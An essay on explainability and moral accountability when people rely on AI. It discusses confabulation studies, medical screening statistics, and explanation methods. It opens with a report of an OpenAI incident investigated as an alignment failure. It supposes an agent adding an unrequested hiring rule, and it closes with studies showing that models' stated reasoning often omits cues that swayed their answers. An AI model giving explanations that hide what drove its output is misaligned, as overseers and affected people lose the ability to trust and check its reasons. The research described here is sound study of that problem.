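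OpenAI did answer for the incident as a company. It presented at a security conference, let the investigators talk to nine of its researchers, and published its own *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the behaviour had emerged more than two months earlier, and that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend) as of security.

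But OpenAI also chose the dates the outside investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on the list of questions, which were similar to ones the investigators had proposed in an earlier post. The investigators were not paid, and said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they said so. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* still called the terms extremely restrictive, and wanted investigators to have the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash. METR had already called for independent investigations into how such motives arise from training, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

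People at OpenAI should be able to answer some questions without understanding the model. They could explain why they used a set of exercises of which an estimated 30 to 40 percent were impossible, and why the company restarted its tests on 7 July after a security problem had led it to pause some of them. People made those decisions and presumably had reasons. The outside investigation did not cover the company's safeguards, so the investigators could not judge whether those reasons were good enough.

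### Asking what the work is for

An engineer can explain how a program works without knowing why anyone should want it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci consider this side of the moral accountability gap particularly important. They argue that engineers and other technology developers find it difficult to systematically discuss with one another what they see as the goal and meaning of their work.

Part of the difficulty is older than AI. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Udo Pesch, who observed that engineers may be unsure whether they are scientists, technicians or business people, and so whether to aim for truth, innovation or market share. They also cite Audley Genus and Andy Stirling, who think that having to account for a technology makes its designers more reflective and more responsive to the people it will affect.

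The argument is plausible, but the experiments on code cannot test it, because the researchers chose the tasks and participants had no reason to discuss what the programs were for. AI could even help, because engineers who spend less time writing code have more time to talk about its purpose.

But they may lose one of the best occasions for doing so if AI also writes the specification, the document that sets out what a program should do. In the student projects that *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) examined, AI agents wrote both the specification and the code. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to specify and build the recruiting software, and the agent itself adds the rule that deducts points for gaps in employment. If she approves it along with everything else, the software will apply a rule that nobody on her team argued for.

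## Are human decisions any easier to explain?

The examples so far assume that the doctor could have explained her decision if she had made it without AI. Many psychologists would doubt that. On their view, people see little of their own thinking, and when asked why they did something, they give a plausible story and sincerely believe it. The doctor may say she ordered a biopsy because of the nodule's ragged edges, when the real cause was a cancer she missed last week. If so, a hospital that uses a program to assess scans has replaced one opaque process with another, and the patient loses little except a comforting story. He may even be better off, because engineers can rerun the program on an altered scan to see whether its score changes, and nobody can do that with the doctor.

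### Reasons people make up

The best-known evidence for this view is Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). Posing as market researchers, they asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left one. When asked why, nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied that it had mattered when the researchers suggested it. In another survey, 378 people compared four different nightgowns and also tended to prefer whichever was on the right.

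In another of their experiments, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. He was friendly in one version and cold in the other. Most of those who saw the cold version found his looks, mannerisms and accent irritating, and said these had made them like him less. But his looks and accent were the same in both versions, so disliking him must have made the students find them irritating.

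Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour by applying a general theory about what makes people do such things, much as an onlooker would, rather than by observing their own mental processes. Their explanations are right when the theory happens to fit. Bortolotti (2018) explains in *Stranger than Fiction* that philosophers and psychologists call it confabulation when someone who does not know the answer gives one anyway, without intending to deceive.

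The stockings experiment showed that position influenced the group's choices, but not which shoppers it influenced. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to detect mistaken explanations from individuals. They showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

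People noticed only 46 of 354 switches (13 percent) when they happened, and no more than 26 percent even counting those they later claimed in interviews to have noticed. Some gave reasons that could only apply to the wrong face, such as the woman's dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile, while holding a picture of someone solemn. Of the people who missed all three switches, 84 percent believed they would have noticed one.

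### How well the evidence has held up

The researchers called this choice blindness, and they have found it repeatedly in their own work. In three earlier versions on a computer, people noticed between 19 and 37 percent of the switches. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) switched jams and teas instead of faces, and people noticed no more than a third of the switches. People missed at least half of the switches even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. According to The Psychologist, a check on whether people did not care enough made no difference.

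The effect seems real, but it does not establish the sceptic's argument. The experimenters asked people to explain a choice they had not made, so a wrong answer does not prove that they didn't know why they made their original choice. They also had no reason to expect a trick, and Johansson and colleagues thought that most would have spotted the switches if told to look for them. More troublingly, independent raters found the explanations of switched choices just as confident, detailed and emotional as the ordinary ones. A patient therefore cannot tell from his doctor's manner whether the reason she gives is the real one.

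Nisbett and Wilson's claim has had a more mixed history. They said they had looked for situations in which people would be wrong about themselves, so their studies are a poor guide to how often people are wrong in general. They also admitted that they had been no better than their participants at predicting what would have an effect. Other psychologists soon objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and a reanalysis of a related experiment found signs that people had some access to these processes. Johansson, Hall and colleagues observed in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006) that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent research on consciousness, but that no research programme was continuing its work.

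A philosophical article, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), argues that the stocking survey tested whether people knew what caused their decision, not whether they could observe themselves deciding. A shopper might correctly remember that the last pair felt smoothest without knowing that its place in the row made it feel that way. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it helps less when someone wants an explanation of what caused the decision.

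The best recent evidence is more favourable to human self-knowledge. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), people made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch. Each option had nine features, such as the size of the home or the quality of its kitchen. Afterwards, people reported how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best fitted people's actual choices. The average correlation, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two experiments with homes and 0.57 in the one with films. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes.

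These people might have inferred their weights afterwards from the choices they remembered, as an outsider could. To check, the researchers showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. The observers estimated the weights less accurately, so people seem to know something about their own decisions that they do not learn from observing their own choices.

This was a favourable test, because the researchers listed the features and told people beforehand to notice how they were choosing. About half of the people choosing homes also relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, though the results were still strong when those people were excluded. Nobody tested whether people would notice an influence that was not on the list, such as which home appeared on the right, so people may well know how much they cared about the kitchen without realising that position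 also mattered.

A doctor who has learned to look for ragged edges and growth has a similar list. She can probably give a rough but unreliable account of how much each sign counted, and she will probably miss how a mistake last week affected her judgment. Her knowledge of her own reasoning is far from complete, but she can still say more about it than about a program's unexplained score.

### Should machines have to explain more than people do?

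In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue that critics hold AI to an unrealistically high standard, perhaps because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. A judge explains a decision by saying what she believed and what she was trying to achieve, and nobody expects her to describe how her brain produced it. Zerilli and colleagues think similar explanations should usually be enough for a machine. For example, a program that sets car insurance premiums could list the driver's age and the number of trips at night, and how much each affected the price.

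People seem to apply a double standard. Bonezzi (2022) reports three experiments suggesting that people demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. The paper also points out that judges, recruiters and doctors often do not explain how they reach their decisions.

Some philosophers defend the double standard. One of their examples is the Boeing 737 Max that crashed in Indonesia in 2018, killing 189 people. Its flight-control software had pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. To prevent another crash, people need to know that the design let a single faulty sensor have this effect. Saying that the software "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it doesn't tell them that. Engineers can inspect and change a design in a way that nobody can inspect and change a brain, so they are more responsible for what the design does.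 Both sides agree that decisions should be as transparent as they reasonably can be, so if machines are easier to inspect than brains, people should hold them to a higher standard of transparency.

This argument works well for the Boeing software, which followed rules that engineers had written, but it is harder to apply to a deep learning model. The same philosophers note that such a model may rely on combinations of pixels that match no human concept, in which case a list of familiar "reasons" would misdescribe it. They conclude that people must then explain its design instead, but that would not tell a patient what was suspicious about his scan. In a later paper, Zerilli also considers when people need explanations that go deeper than reasons, so the two sides may disagree less than the phrase "double standard" suggests.

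In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill divides Zerilli and colleagues' argument into two steps: opaque AI is at least as transparent as a human decision-maker, and if so, it is a mistake to worry that it should be more transparent. Whether or not the first step is right, the second does not settle whether AI weakens moral accountability, because that question is about the person who uses the machine. Suppose a doctor used to ask a radiologist about difficult scans. The radiologist's mind was opaque too, but she could ask him what he saw, object that it looked like an old scar, and pass on his reply. If a program that gives only an unexplained score replaces him, she can no longer do any of this, even if the program is no more opaque than his brain.

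### A reason is also a promise

Peters (2022) argues in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* that when people give a reason for a decision, they also commit themselves to acting on that reason in future. If a recruiter says she rejected someone for lack of experience, her colleagues will expect her to apply the same standard to the next applicant. If she then hires someone with even less experience, they can call her inconsistent, which most people try to avoid. So even if her reason was untrue when she gave it, it may accurately explain her later decisions.

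Post hoc explanations do not work this way. Peters imagines a program that predicts who will commit another crime. A second program attributes one prediction to the person's age, but the first program had used ethnicity, which was correlated with age in the records. The explanation does not change the first program, which will keep using ethnicity until a human finds and corrects the error.

Peters finds some support for his view in choice blindness itself. In one follow-up, people who saw the same faces again kept choosing the one they had been tricked into defending. In another experiment, people rated a policy statement and then received false feedback that they had taken the opposite side. Many did not notice, and defended the view they had not expressed. The change in attitude was still there a week later, especially among those who had given reasons.

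These experiments suggest that giving reasons can make people stick to a position, but not that it makes them wiser, since an experimenter had covertly given them that position. They also tested whether people kept to the same choice, whereas Peters's argument needs people to apply the same reason to new cases. He adds that people rarely accuse each other of inconsistency, which suggests to him that most reasons are fairly reliable. But it may only mean that few people check, so the recruiter with 600 applications could contradict herself without anyone noticing.

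A harder case is when someone gives a reason that had no effect on the decision. Suppose the recruiter dislikes an applicant within a minute of meeting him and rejects him. When he asks why, she sincerely tells him that clients would struggle with his accent, but like the students who watched the cold teacher, she minds the accent only because she dislikes the man. He still does not know why he was rejected, and if he pays for speech lessons, he may be wasting his money.

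Her reason can still be useful, because other people can challenge it. A colleague might point out that she hired two people with the same accent last year. She would then have to name a real difference, withdraw the reason or admit that she does not know why she turned him down. But this takes a colleague who remembers those two people and is willing to argue. If nobody objects, keeping her commitment will make things worse, because she will start rejecting everyone with that accent. The commitment also will not stop her from taking instant dislikes, which her employer could discover only by comparing many of her decisions, as Nisbett and Wilson did with the stockings.

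The reply therefore holds better for some purposes than for others. A patient deciding whether to have a biopsy mainly needs a good reason to have one, and ragged edges are a good reason even if they were not why the doctor recommended it. An investigator looking into a needless biopsy wants to know why the doctor actually recommended it, and would be misled by a good reason that she did not act on. Such a reason also falls short of what Gardner valued, which was the ability to give one's real reason instead of a better one.

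A doctor who relies on an opaque program can make commitments too, but more limited ones. If she says she ordered the biopsy because the program flagged the scan, a colleague can expect her to do the same with the next flagged scan or explain why not. But she cannot promise to treat similar nodules alike, because she does not know which nodules the program treats as similar, and its developer may change that in the next update.

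Some human decisions are hard to explain because, as Peters notes, experts often learn a rule consciously, practise it until it becomes automatic, and then forget it. A radiologist may be following sound training even if she can't say why a shadow worries her. But Peters admits that people absorb prejudices in the same way, so a hunch deserves some trust only if other people have checked the training and the results.

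### Who has something to lose?

Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, accept much of what the sceptic says about human psychology but draw a different conclusion. People hold each other responsible despite having limited knowledge and control of what they do, so Vallor and Vierkant call these limits a "red herring" that cannot explain what is special about AI. They think the real difference is vulnerability, because a person who harms someone can feel shame or lose a friend or a job, while an AI system cannot.

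Vallor and Vierkant's argument depends on the view, which they share with others, that responsibility is a skill people help each other maintain. They compare it to mountain biking. Many philosophers start instead by asking what abilities a person must have before others may blame her. When a victim is angry and the person who hurt him feels remorse, she may take more care in future, even if she could not have foreseen the harm. The victim's anger improves her only if she can be moved by it.

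In two hypothetical cases, a wrong diagnosis leaves a patient permanently disabled. In the first, a doctor makes the diagnosis and honestly cannot say, even with hindsight, why she missed the disease. She and the patient still know that she must answer for it, and his distress may make her consult colleagues more often. In the second, the patient uploads his test results and an automated system sends back the diagnosis. A medical professional checks samples of the system's work but never meets patients, and engineers and data scientists share the job of evaluating it. None of these people clearly owes the patient an answer, and possibly none of them thinks they do.

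Vallor and Vierkant then change the second case so that a single medic invented, built and deployed the system. She understands the diagnosis no better than the team did, but she is obviously the one who must answer to the patient. They conclude that the difficulty came from the number of people involved. Llorca Albareda holds a similar view, and Vallor and Vierkant likewise grant that companies and bureaucracies had the problem before AI. They think AI makes it worse by breaking up tasks that one person used to do from start to finish.

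The lone inventor example is convincing about who is answerable, but the inventor can't explain the result any better than the biologist who trained her own model on nests. Vallor and Vierkant use "answer" broadly, to include an apology, a remedy or a promise to change, and the inventor can offer all of these. Her ignorance may be irrelevant to whether she owes an answer, but it does affect whether she can explain the result.

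Another of their examples suggests that knowledge and control matter even for their own purposes. An airline desk agent faces a stranded passenger whom a computer has rebooked. A decade earlier she could have phoned someone and argued for him. Now she can only read him what is on her screen, which he already knows. She is vulnerable, since she has to stand there while he is angry, but she cannot learn anything from his anger because she had no part in the decision and cannot change it. So exposing someone to the passenger's reaction does no good unless she also knows something about the decision or has some power over it.

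Exposure can also make people less honest. Toyota's early factory workers, for example, hid their mistakes from managers who punished them. Vallor and Vierkant say that reactions must be fair and proportionate to improve anyone. Their paper does not test whether a patient's distress usually makes doctors more careful or more defensive, and it leaves the solution to future work. The Centre for Technomoral Futures' *The Vulnerability Gap* describes a doctoral project to develop the idea, supervised by both philosophers and due to run until 2028.

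### What AI takes away

If people never fully know why they act, the moral accountability gap is better measured against what an operator could have explained without the AI, since she could never have given a complete explanation. That comparison should include how far others could have questioned her reasons and held her to them.

By that measure, the loss varies widely. A recruiter who used to choose people on a first impression could explain very little, and software with a readable scoring rule may let her explain more, if she reads it. A doctor who used to compare a nodule's edges and growth with last year's scan loses much more if she comes to rely on a score. The patient with the automated diagnosis loses even more, since he has nobody to ask. Following Vallor and Vierkant's argument, the hospital could give him a doctor who must face him when the system is wrong. But unless she can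 also look into his case and change what happens next, she will be in the same position as the airline desk agent.

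## Is a good track record enough, or must operators know the system's reasons?

A doctor who knows only how often a program is right can still give a patient part of an answer. Suppose the program screens 10,000 people, 100 of whom are ill. It flags 90 percent of the ill people and clears 95 percent of the well ones.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Well | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
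| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The program flags 585 people, and only 90 of them, or 15.4 percent, are ill. The share is low even though the program makes few mistakes, because well people outnumber ill people by 99 to 1. The 5 percent of well people it wrongly flags therefore far outnumber the 90 percent of ill people it correctly flags.

The doctor can tell a flagged patient that his chance of being ill was 1 in 100 before the scan and is now about 15 in 100. If the program had cleared him, his chance would have fallen to about 1 in 940. She can add that if all 585 flagged people have a biopsy, doctors will find 90 illnesses, and the other 495 people will have had a biopsy they didn't need. These numbers are a justifying reason for a further test, and he can weigh them against the risks of a biopsy.

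But she would have to give all 585 people the same answer. She cannot tell this patient whether he is one of the 90 or one of the 495, or what in his scan set off the flag. If he mentions an old scar on his lung, she does not know whether the program flagged the scar as a tumour. If it did, his chance of being ill is probably back near 1 in 100.

Even the 15.4 percent applies only to people like those in the example. In a specialist clinic where 1,000 of every 10,000 patients are ill, the same program would flag 900 ill people and 450 well ones, so two in three flagged patients would be ill. To use the record, the doctor has to know which group her patient belongs to, and the patient may belong to several, such as smokers, people under forty and people with scars.

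### What doctors already accept without an explanation

The philosopher Alex London thinks a good track record is often the best that medicine can offer. In their review of the debate, Blackman and Veerapen treat him as the main representative of writers who put accuracy before explanation. London argued in 2019 that doctors know so little about how diseases and treatments work that careful tests of a treatment are often more reliable than the theory behind it. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to steady patients' moods for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain.

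London also points out that plausible explanations have led doctors to harm people. Surgeons long removed as much breast tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because they believed this made the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that it did not. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because these people were getting cancer and dying more often than the comparison group. A doctor at the time could have given her patient a clear and sincere reason for either treatment.

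London concludes that hospitals put patients at risk if they choose a less accurate program just because people can understand it. He called a blanket preference for such programs a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) responds to that charge. Instead of explanations, London wants hospitals to test each program on the exact task they plan to use it for, compare it with current practice, and use it only for that task.

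One of London's examples shows why the exact task matters. Researchers trained a neural network to estimate which patients with pneumonia would die, and it rated people with asthma as safer than average. They were safer, but only because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the scores to decide who could go home would have put them in danger. The researchers chose a less accurate model in which they could see and change the weight given to asthma. London replies that the network's predictions were accurate for patients under normal care, and that the mistake would be to use them for a different question. He is right about the mistake, but someone has to notice it first, and seeing that asthma lowered the score would make a doctor suspicious.

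Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, list four things a good record should cover: how the program performs against known answers and real data, whether its results reflect something real or only the way developers built the model, how well such systems have worked in the past, and what experts think of the program. If all four are satisfactory, a doctor is justified in believing the program's results.

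They do not think this justifies her in acting on them. Suppose a reliable program predicts that a premature baby will develop a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, to be safe. Another, also to be safe, waits for the first symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both doctors have the same prediction, but it doesn't settle which risk is worse. So if the baby's mother asks why the doctor is giving antibiotics now, the doctor can give a real answer without knowing how the program works. She can explain how likely the infection is, what the drug might do, and why she would rather treat too early than too late, but not what about this baby led the program to its prediction.

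Durán and Jongsma also compare AI to an MRI scanner, which doctors use and answer for without fully understanding it. But a scanner produces a picture, and a doctor can point to a torn ligament in it as her reason without knowing how the magnets made the picture. She can't do this when an AI system gives her only a score for cancer.

Critics quoted by Blackman and Veerapen have found similar problems with the comparison to drugs. A doctor who prescribes lithium may not know how it works, but she knows what she considered when she chose it for this patient. Drugs also tend to work much the same in different hospitals, while AI programs may not. One program for detecting diabetic eye disease did better than specialists during training but could not grade many of the images taken in a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was so poor. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* (Qi,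 Shi and colleagues, 2026) warns that much of the published evidence on AI in cancer care uses past records, often from a single hospital, and that a program that looks excellent there may do worse elsewhere.

These are good reasons to check the record again in every hospital, but weaker reasons to demand explanations, because people can notice that a model rejects dark photographs without understanding how it works.

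### What it could cost to refuse

If doctors insist on explanations, how much patients lose depends on how much better the opaque systems are. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes MAI-DxO, a system that works through a case by asking questions and ordering tests. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it reached the right diagnosis 83 percent of the time. General physicians scored 36 percent with textbooks and internet searches, and 22 percent without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and the physicians 47 percent.

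In every 100 very hard cases, the system made 47 more correct diagnoses than physicians using their reference works. The difference may be smaller in a real hospital, because specialists or teams usually handle cases this hard (박, 2026, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, citing TechCrunch). EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the test was a simulation and did not establish what would happen to patients. Even if the true advantage were half as large, a hospital would need a very good reason to turn the system down.

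Patients may not have to choose between a correct diagnosis and an explained one. Many rare diseases are hard to think of but fairly easy to confirm. If the system suggests one, the doctor can test for it and use the result to explain the diagnosis, as she would if a well-read colleague had suggested it.

Models that people can read are sometimes as accurate as opaque ones. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whose view Blackman and Veerapen discuss, denies that deep learning models necessarily predict better than readable ones. When an opaque model isn't more accurate, London's argument gives no reason to prefer it.

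The choice is harder when the operator must act on a prediction before anyone can confirm it. For example, no one can test in advance whether a defendant will offend again or whether a new manager will stay at a company.

### An operator who disagrees with the system

Baum and colleagues use a hiring decision to argue that operators need a system's reasons as well as its recommendation. In their example, a hiring system gives Herbert, a human resources manager, its top three candidates for a management job. He has already read the top ten applications and put April, a Black woman, in his own top three, but the system left her out.

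If April has suffered discrimination, Baum and colleagues think she should be able to hold someone responsible, unlike a person harmed by a natural disaster. The developers may not be the right people to blame. They may have built the least biased system possible, and it may still treat a few applicants unfairly in ways they could not foresee. Baum and colleagues conclude that a human should usually make the final decision.

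However, people are directly responsible only for what they are in a position to know they are doing. Someone who flips a light switch and, through a freak fault, electrocutes a neighbour is responsible for turning on the light but not for the electrocution. Similarly, if Herbert follows a system with a good reputation and a hidden bias, he knows he is rejecting April but not that he is discriminating against her.

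Herbert is in a worse position if he disagrees with the system. He likes April's experience, her grades from Yale, her foreign language and her work abroad, but he knows these reasons are not conclusive. The system may have marked her down because of a fault or a bias. Or it may have done so because people with this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs, in which case her strengths are together a reason not to hire her. Herbert cannot tell which, so he cannot weigh the system's reasons against his own. Baum and colleagues conclude that his decision will be arbitrary either way.

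They also consider the objection that such disagreements are rare. They reply that if Herbert and the system nearly always agree, the company gains nothing by using both. The system can improve his decisions only by disagreeing with him, and he most needs its reasons when it does.

If Herbert knew the system's reasons, he could find out why its recommendation differs from his own view. He may be wrong about how much experience April has, which he can check. Or he and the system may have the same facts but treat them differently. In one version of the story, April's mother bribed Yale to admit her, so the system ignores her degree and also counts the bribe as a sign of bad character. Herbert, who has few scruples, thinks a rich and well-connected family would be useful to the company. Once he knows how the system treated the bribe, he can change his mind or overrule the system, and either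 way he understands the choice he is making. Learning only that the system would have recommended April if there had been no bribe would help him less, because he still wouldn't know whether the bribe cancelled out the degree, counted against her, or did both.

"Arbitrary" is too strong a word for Herbert's decision if he has a track record to go on, and Baum and colleagues concede in a footnote that a track record sometimes helps. Suppose a doctor and a program judge the same 1,000 scans, each deciding only whether the patient is ill, and later tests show who was right. The program was right on 900 scans and the doctor on 800, and both were wrong on 50. They therefore disagreed on 200 scans, and the program was right on 150 of those. That record gives the doctor a good reason to follow the program whenever they disagree.

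The doctor and the program agreed on 800 scans and were right on 750 of them, or nearly 94 percent, which is better than either did overall. So the company in the story may benefit from using both Herbert and the system even when they agree, because it can be more confident in the result.

But the example also shows what reasons could add. From the track record, the doctor knows that the program is right in three out of four disagreements, but not in which ones. If she always gives way, she will judge 900 scans correctly, as many as the program would without her, and give up the 50 cases in which she was right and the program was wrong. If the program's reasons helped her recognise half of those cases, without leading her to overrule it when it was right, she would judge 925 correctly.

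Herbert probably does not even have a record like this. As Baum and colleagues point out, it can be hard to tell whether anyone has found the best applicant. A company can see how the people it hired perform, but not how the people it rejected would have performed.

Although Baum and colleagues focus mainly on blame, their argument may work better for moral accountability. Someone could still blame Herbert for relying on a system he did not understand. But if April asks why he passed her over, he can only say that the system is usually right, which he could say to every other rejected applicant. If he knew the system's reasons, he could tell her which considerations he accepted and why. Coeckelbergh would say that he owes her this explanation.

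### How explanation methods work

Baum and colleagues want systems to state what counted for and against a recommendation, and how much. Most existing methods provide something simpler. HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* reports that Boris Babic and colleagues, who are sceptical of these methods, distinguish interpretable models from "explainable" AI. An interpretable model is simple enough for people to read. In "explainable" AI, an opaque model still makes the decisions, and developers add a simpler model whose outputs are close to the opaque model's.

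LIME is a well-known method of this second type. To explain why a model flagged a scan, LIME divides the scan into patches and makes many copies with different patches blanked out. It runs the model on each copy and records the score. Then it looks for a simple formula that roughly reproduces those scores by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points for each patch, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original scan. The patches with the most points are the explanation. The formula works only for scans very similar to this one, so the next patient's scan needs a new one.

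Other methods use the model's internal calculations. One of the simplest works out how much slightly brightening each pixel would change the score, then colours the pixels that matter most to make a heat map over the scan.

These methods can expose serious mistakes. Baum and colleagues mention a model that labels an animal a wolf because there is snow in the picture. A doctor might similarly find that a program had responded to a hospital's label in the corner of the scan. She learns less when the heat map highlights the nodule, because it shows where the model responded but not whether it responded to the nodule's ragged edges, density or size. Baum and colleagues accept that LIME's explanations are only a starting point for finding reasons.

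Methods can also explain the same output differently. A model might give a nodule a score of 90 if it has ragged edges, has grown since last year, or both, and 10 otherwise. This patient's nodule has both features.

One way to measure how much each feature mattered is to remove it and see how far the score falls. Removing either the ragged edges or the growth leaves the score at 90, because the other feature is enough to keep it there, so each gets 0 points. Another way is to start with a smooth nodule that has not grown and add one feature. Either feature raises the score from 10 to 90, so each gets 80 points. A popular method called SHAP averages each feature's contribution over every order in which the features could be added. Whichever comes first adds 80 points and the other adds nothing, so each gets 40.

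All of these calculations are correct, but they measure different things. Depending on which one she saw, a doctor might tell her patient that the ragged edges had no effect on the result or that they decided it. She could read the rule of a model this simple to see what was going on, but a deep learning model gives her no rule to read. LIME's results can also vary with how it divides the scan and which copies it happens to make.

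Durán and Jongsma object that such methods only move the problem, because a doctor who does not know why she should trust the model's score has no better reason to trust a heat map drawn by another opaque program. This goes a little too far, because developers can test the explanations. They can check how closely LIME's formula reproduces the model's scores on similar scans. They can also scramble the model's weights and draw the heat map again. If the map hardly changes, it cannot be showing what the model learned, and some widely used methods fail this test. But a doctor who trusts a heat map because it passed such tests is again relying on a track record, that of the explanation method.

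*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can help doctors understand what a system does, make more accurate decisions with it, and justify those decisions. This seems right about justification when the explanation leads a doctor to evidence she can judge for herself. If a heat map draws her attention to a nodule she had overlooked, and she sees that its edges are ragged, she has a reason of her own, and it no longer matters how accurately the map reflected the model. If she looks and sees nothing wrong, she can point to the area the map highlighted, but the map hasn't given her a reason.

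### Do explanations improve judgement?

Ideally, explanations would help people accept good advice and reject bad advice. In the 2025 trial by Hur, Lee and colleagues, doctors moved further towards the AI's advice when it came with a chart explaining it. But the trial measured only how far they moved, so it doesn't show whether they got better at judging the advice. The 2021 experiments by Bansal and colleagues measured responses to good and bad advice separately, and explanations made people more likely to accept both.

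That result concerned reviews and law school questions, and doctors reading scans might do better because they know more about the subject. To find out, researchers would have to give doctors a mixture of right and wrong recommendations, with and without explanations. In the example of the 1,000 scans, they would test whether explanations helped the doctor reject the program's recommendation in some of the 50 cases she was right about, without also rejecting it in more of the 150 she was wrong about. An explanation that only made her more confident in the program would not help her with any of the 50.

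An explanation that fails this test may still help a doctor talk to her patient, but it could make the conversation misleading. If she accepts a wrong recommendation because its chart looked convincing, she can give a more detailed account of her mistaken decision, which the patient may find harder to question than a bare score.

### Neither sufficient nor necessary

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that explainability is "neither a sufficient nor a necessary condition" for closing responsibility gaps. They set a high standard for explainability, requiring that a user be able to see, study and understand how the system mathematically turns inputs into outputs. They use the term "technical solutionism" for the expectation that better technology of this kind will be enough to solve problems that are partly social and political.

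There are good reasons to think that explainability is not sufficient. Responsibility may be spread across many people and programs, so understanding one program explains only part of the result. A complex system may be understandable only to a few experts who study it at length after the event, which doesn't help a patient who has to decide about a biopsy this afternoon. The people involved may also lack the knowledge or power to act on what they learn.

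Examples from ordinary software support them. Dividing an annual income by 26 is easy to understand, but the welfare caseworker still could not tell the claimant why he owed money. The recruiter could have read the rule that penalised gaps in employment, but never had occasion to. An explanation also does not always justify a decision. If Herbert learned that the system had marked April down because of her postcode, he would understand the recommendation but have no good reason to follow it.

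Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that explainability is not necessary, using the examples of a commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable system on a mission and a manager who knowingly puts an unpredictable car on the road. Both can answer for their decisions, but the manager cannot tell a widow why the car turned into her husband's path. The examples therefore show that people can be culpable, and can answer some questions, without explainability, but they leave part of the moral accountability gap open.

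Operators can sometimes also answer questions about a particular case without explainability. A doctor does not need to know what the program detected if she sees the ragged edges herself or has confirmed a rare disease with a blood test. Operators need the system's reasons only if they based the decision mainly on its output and someone asks about their own case. Even then, they do not need to follow the mathematics. Knowing the few considerations that mattered most, and whether each counted for or against, would usually be enough, which is roughly what Baum and colleagues ask for.

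Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are therefore right about explainability as they define it, but some operators need reasons that they cannot get from a track record. Training the doctor in the program's limits would help her give the flagged patient an honest account of the 15.4 percent, but it would not help her tell him what the program found in his scan.

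## Can an AI system's stated reasons stand in for a person's?

Suppose the hospital switches to a program that uses a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. It recommends a biopsy and adds that the nodule has ragged edges and has grown by three millimetres since last year. The doctor can now read the patient a reason, where before she had only a score. If he asks what else the nodule could be, she can type in his question and read out the reply.

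The patient might still doubt that the edges and the growth led the program to recommend a biopsy, because a language model can write a plausible reason for almost any conclusion. Even if those features did lead to the recommendation, it is unclear whose reasons they are, since the program cannot be held to them and the doctor may never have considered them.

### Planting a cue

Researchers can test a model's explanation by making a change to the input that alters the output, then checking whether the explanation mentions that change, even though they cannot simply read the model's reasons from its weights. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives a hypothetical example. A model reads that Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and interprets this as generosity. The researchers add one word, so that Jordan "secretly" stayed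 late, and the model now decides that Jordan wanted to take the credit. The added word must have caused the change, so an explanation that leaves out the secrecy is not faithful, meaning it does not report what influenced the output.

Most of these tests use multiple-choice questions. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) asks a model each question twice, first without a cue and then with one that points to a wrong option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, he checks whether its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its final answer, acknowledges the cue. Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study was similar, but a shopper can't repeat the choice with no memory of the first time.

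In early tests, AI models' explanations often left out what had influenced their answers. According to Young, Miles Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that cues such as an expert's supposed opinion swayed models' answers, but the models' explanations never mentioned these cues. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two newer models that write out long reasoning. When a cue had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent.

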